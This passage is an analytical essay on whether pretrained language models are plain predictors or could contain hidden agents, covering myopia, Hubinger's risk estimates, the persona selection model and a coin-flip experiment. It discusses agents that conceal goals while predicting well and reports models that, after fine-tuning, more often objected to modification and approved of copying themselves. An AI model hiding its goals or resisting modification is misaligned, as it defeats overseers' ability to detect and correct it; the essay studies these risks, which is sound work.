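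Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees in a comment on the post that models should eventually become much smarter than people and think very differently. But he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would write or *via* predicting it, which the loss function doesn't settle. In the first case, the model works out the answer by its own methods and then uses it to predict the person. In the second, it has learned the steps that people write down when they reason, and it gets the right answer by following them.

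Christiano suggests comparing two ways of having a model forecast the outcome of a news story. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while thinking through the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing human reasoning. He thinks each method is better in some respects, since models also have a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack. However, the comparison is confounded because writing out the steps also gives the model more computation, which Hubinger and colleagues list as a separate benefit.

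If a model reasons by predicting people, the goals that organise its reasoning mostly belong to those people and change with the prompt. If it reasons in order to predict people, some of its most capable thinking doesn't belong to any character, and a goal of the model's own could direct that thinking. Christiano expects the second description to fit in the limit of perfect prediction. But he also expects AI to transform the world well before that limit, so he regards which description fits the systems that do so as an empirical question.

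Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, argues in another comment that the answer depends heavily on limits on computation. We can infer little about what a limited system will learn from what a loss function would reward in an unlimited one. People would benefit from predicting lottery numbers, for instance, but we learn almost nothing about how they think from the fact that they can't. A limited predictor has to use its computation where it reduces error most. Copying the process that produces a person's systematic errors is often the way to predict them with the least computation, and it would make the model think somewhat like a person. Random errors are rarely worth the computation needed to predict them. Kulveit allows that a model's architecture and limits could also favour very unhuman methods.

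In one of his examples, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that gives a 20% probability to the next nonsense word someone makes up. Suppose such words are one token in a million, and an ordinary model gives each a probability of one in a million. Predicting them at 20% would lower the average loss by 0.000012 nats, about a quarter of the reduction from exact addition in the earlier example. For this tiny gain, the model would need extraordinarily detailed knowledge of each writer. Real models stop far short of that, so Kulveit's question about the resources required matters more for them than what a perfect predictor would do.

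### The case against an agent

In ordinary pretraining, a model's output has no effect on the text it sees next. Suppose a model lowered the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.4 to push the text towards something easier to predict. Its loss on that token would rise by 0.22 nats, and it would gain nothing later because the training document would continue unchanged. Gradient descent would therefore weaken this habit. A transformer can compute information at one position that helps it predict later tokens, since later positions can read earlier activations, but this can't change the text.

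Hubinger and colleagues call such an objective myopic. An agent that hides its goal can't be myopic, because it has to care about some future outcome that gives it a reason to predict well now. It also has to know that it is a model in training. That knowledge helps very little in predicting most web text, though it may help with machine-learning papers or the output of other AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to develop it eventually. A hidden agent also gets little use from long-term goals or knowledge of training unless it has both, much as the components of exact addition are of little use separately.

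However, to predict people who plan for the long term, a model needs some machinery for long-term planning, which is part of what an agent needs. Hubinger and colleagues think that gradient descent might turn this machinery to the model's own use, and that this is especially likely once reinforcement learning begins.

Language models have some effect on the world of text. Kulveit and Rose Hadshar point out in *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais* (2023) that some of what models write ends up on the internet. In *Bridging Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit concludes that models lack a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. He warns that closing the loop could make models more aware of themselves and give them a drive to reduce prediction error by changing the world. In ordinary pretraining the loop is very loose. A model's writing may appear in its successors' training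 text, but its own training never rewarded it for making their task easier.

Another argument against a hidden agent is that prediction is a simple goal. Any model with a low loss needs a good model of the world, so Hubinger and colleagues compare how much else each candidate has to specify. "Satisfy human preferences" is a complicated goal, so a model could be much simpler if it had a simpler goal and worked out what people want only when it needed to. "Predict the next token" adds so little complexity that replacing it with another goal would make the model hardly any simpler.

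They point out that a predictor also needs a "camera", which specifies the source of data it is predicting and what to do when several sources are possible. "Do whatever brings the most power" might be a shorter instruction, because an agent could work out everything else from it. But the agent also needs a camera to tell how well it is achieving its goal. The comparison could depend on which camera is simpler, so they suggest collecting training data as simply as possible. Their comparison resembles the complexity term in the loss-complexity formula, but nobody has measured either quantity for a real model.

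Planning also uses capacity. An agent that works out why it should predict well before it predicts has less computation left for the text than a plain predictor. After pretraining, though, this pressure to save computation may not keep a model from forming its own goals. *AI 2027*, a forecast that a commenter quotes in the discussion of *the persona selection model*, describes how the pressure could instead create them. Its pretrained models are harmless simulators of authors. Later training teaches them to gather information and resources in order to be helpful. Reasoning from helpfulness to these means takes computation, so training gradually removes the reasoning, and the models end up pursuing information and resources for their own sake.

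### Hubinger's estimate

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, says that training on a purely predictive loss should give a predictor and not an agent, even in the limit. He thinks experience with much larger models has supported this. At the beginning of 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretraining would be a catastrophic problem on its own, and he has since lowered it to 1–5%. His 2024 estimates for the dangers of later training were higher: 10–15% for reinforcement learning that inadvertently selects misaligned characters, and 20–25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks that rewards seeking power.

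These figures are personal judgements and could not be calculated from loss. At the entropy floor, an agent that predicted perfectly for ulterior reasons would have the same loss as a plain predictor. Hubinger's claim about the limit therefore depends on a claim about inductive bias (that prediction is simple) and a claim about the training set-up (that nothing rewards the model for influencing text). Experience with larger models is evidence against an agent of limited ability, which would probably have given itself away at some point. It is weaker evidence against a very capable agent, which would behave like an ordinary predictor for as long as that served its goal.

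### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, propose that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) provides some of the evidence. It reports a direction in the activations of post-trained Gemma and Llama models that corresponds to behaving like an assistant. When researchers pushed the base versions of these models in that direction, the models tended to complete descriptions of themselves as helpful kinds of people. The Assistant therefore seems to build on human characters that the base model could already portray.

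A critic in the online discussion objects that much of the behavioural evidence would have fitted the theory whichever way it came out. For example, fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in other ways, and supporters explain this by saying that malicious people write such code. The critic says that if the model had not become malicious, they could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who make mistakes. A co-author of the post replies that the vulnerabilities in the training examples looked deliberate, so the theory did favour the observed outcome.

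Even if the theory is right about the Assistant, there could be another agent behind it. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views:

- On the operating-system view, the model only runs a simulation, and all agency belongs to the characters in it.
- On the router view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. It could switch between them to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal.
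- On the shoggoth view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

They also consider a human-like actor who plays the Assistant, and a story whose plot corrupts the Assistant. Nearly all of this concerns post-trained models. In a footnote, they mention the more extreme view that a base model is already an agent that uses a predictive model for its own ends, but they don't discuss it further.

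### The coin-flip test

One experiment compares a base model with its post-trained version. Each is given a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. In one example, heads means working out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, during the user's turn, so the model has to predict what the user will report, not how the Assistant will answer. The post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

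The test had 50 versions. Each paired one of five tasks that the post-trained model liked with one of five that it disliked, and every pair appeared twice, with heads and tails swapped. The post-trained model gave a much higher probability to the outcome it preferred. The base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

Each view can explain the result. The model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, as on the shoggoth view. It may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant prefers. Or, on the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits may have leaked into text by other characters. Marks and colleagues take the result as evidence against the extreme claim that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor. But they say they are uncertain which view is right, and they don't think their observations as a whole give much reason to prefer one.

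The test shows even less about whether base models have goals. The team chose the tasks according to the post-trained model's preferences, so the even split means only that the base model doesn't already share them. A base model with an unrelated goal could give the same result. So could an agent that was hiding its goal, because 50% is the accurate prediction for a fair coin. The comparison is still good evidence that these preferences came from post-training.

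A skewed prediction, even in the post-trained model, isn't full agency, since an agent also acts to get what it prefers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between the preferences that researchers measure in language models and what the models do to satisfy them. The gap was consistent across a range of recent models, though the tests did not include the latest frontier models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) shows how easily later training can create stated preferences. Its fine-tuning dialogues gave models self-descriptions that contained no goals, yet some of the models then more often objected to being modified and approved of copying themselves. The models only answered questions about scenarios, so it is unknown whether they would have acted on these preferences.

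### What slack adds to each case

Hubinger and colleagues point out that an agent whose goal is not prediction has two options in pretraining. It can pursue its goal directly and predict somewhat worse, or it can predict as well as possible as a means to its goal. Only the first option obviously requires slack. An agent that acted on a preference for grammatical text, for example, would lose accuracy on every badly written web page, and such pages are common enough that training would push against the preference in nearly every batch.

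The second option requires only enough slack to cover the increase in loss from the agent's extra machinery. If that machinery took up 70 million parameters in a model of Chinchilla's size, or a thousandth of the total, the lost capacity would add about 0.00003 nats per token, according to the refitted scaling formula. This is a smaller increase than the addition shortcut causes, so the effect of the agent's extra reasoning could be indistinguishable from noise, as Carlsmith allows.

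Training might still remove the agent's extra machinery. An extra loss of 0.00003 nats per token adds up to 42 million nats over 1.4 trillion tokens. The free energy formula would then favor the plain predictor unless its learning coefficient were about 1.5 million higher than the agent's. But as with the addition shortcut, the machinery could survive if the model had spare parameters or if no series of small improvements led to its removal.

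Training would put almost no pressure on what a model with its own goals did in very rare contexts, and none on what it did in contexts with zero probability in the training distribution. But the same is true of any odd behavior confined to those contexts, and most conceivable odd behaviors, such as switching to French after some strange prompt, have nothing to do with goals.

Because of this slack, critics of Yudkowsky and Soares can't argue that a low loss would have exposed or eliminated a model with other aims. But slack alone doesn't make such a model likely. Something also has to push training towards it, such as a simpler description, planning machinery that the model already has, or a reward for results in the world. There is little evidence that pretraining provides such a push, and rewards for results in the world are largely absent until reinforcement learning begins.

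Hubinger's argument depends on the inductive bias favouring plain prediction, not on the gap being small. Training for longer on more text would select more strongly against agents that sacrifice accuracy, but an agent that predicted well as a means to another goal could survive even if the gap fell to zero.
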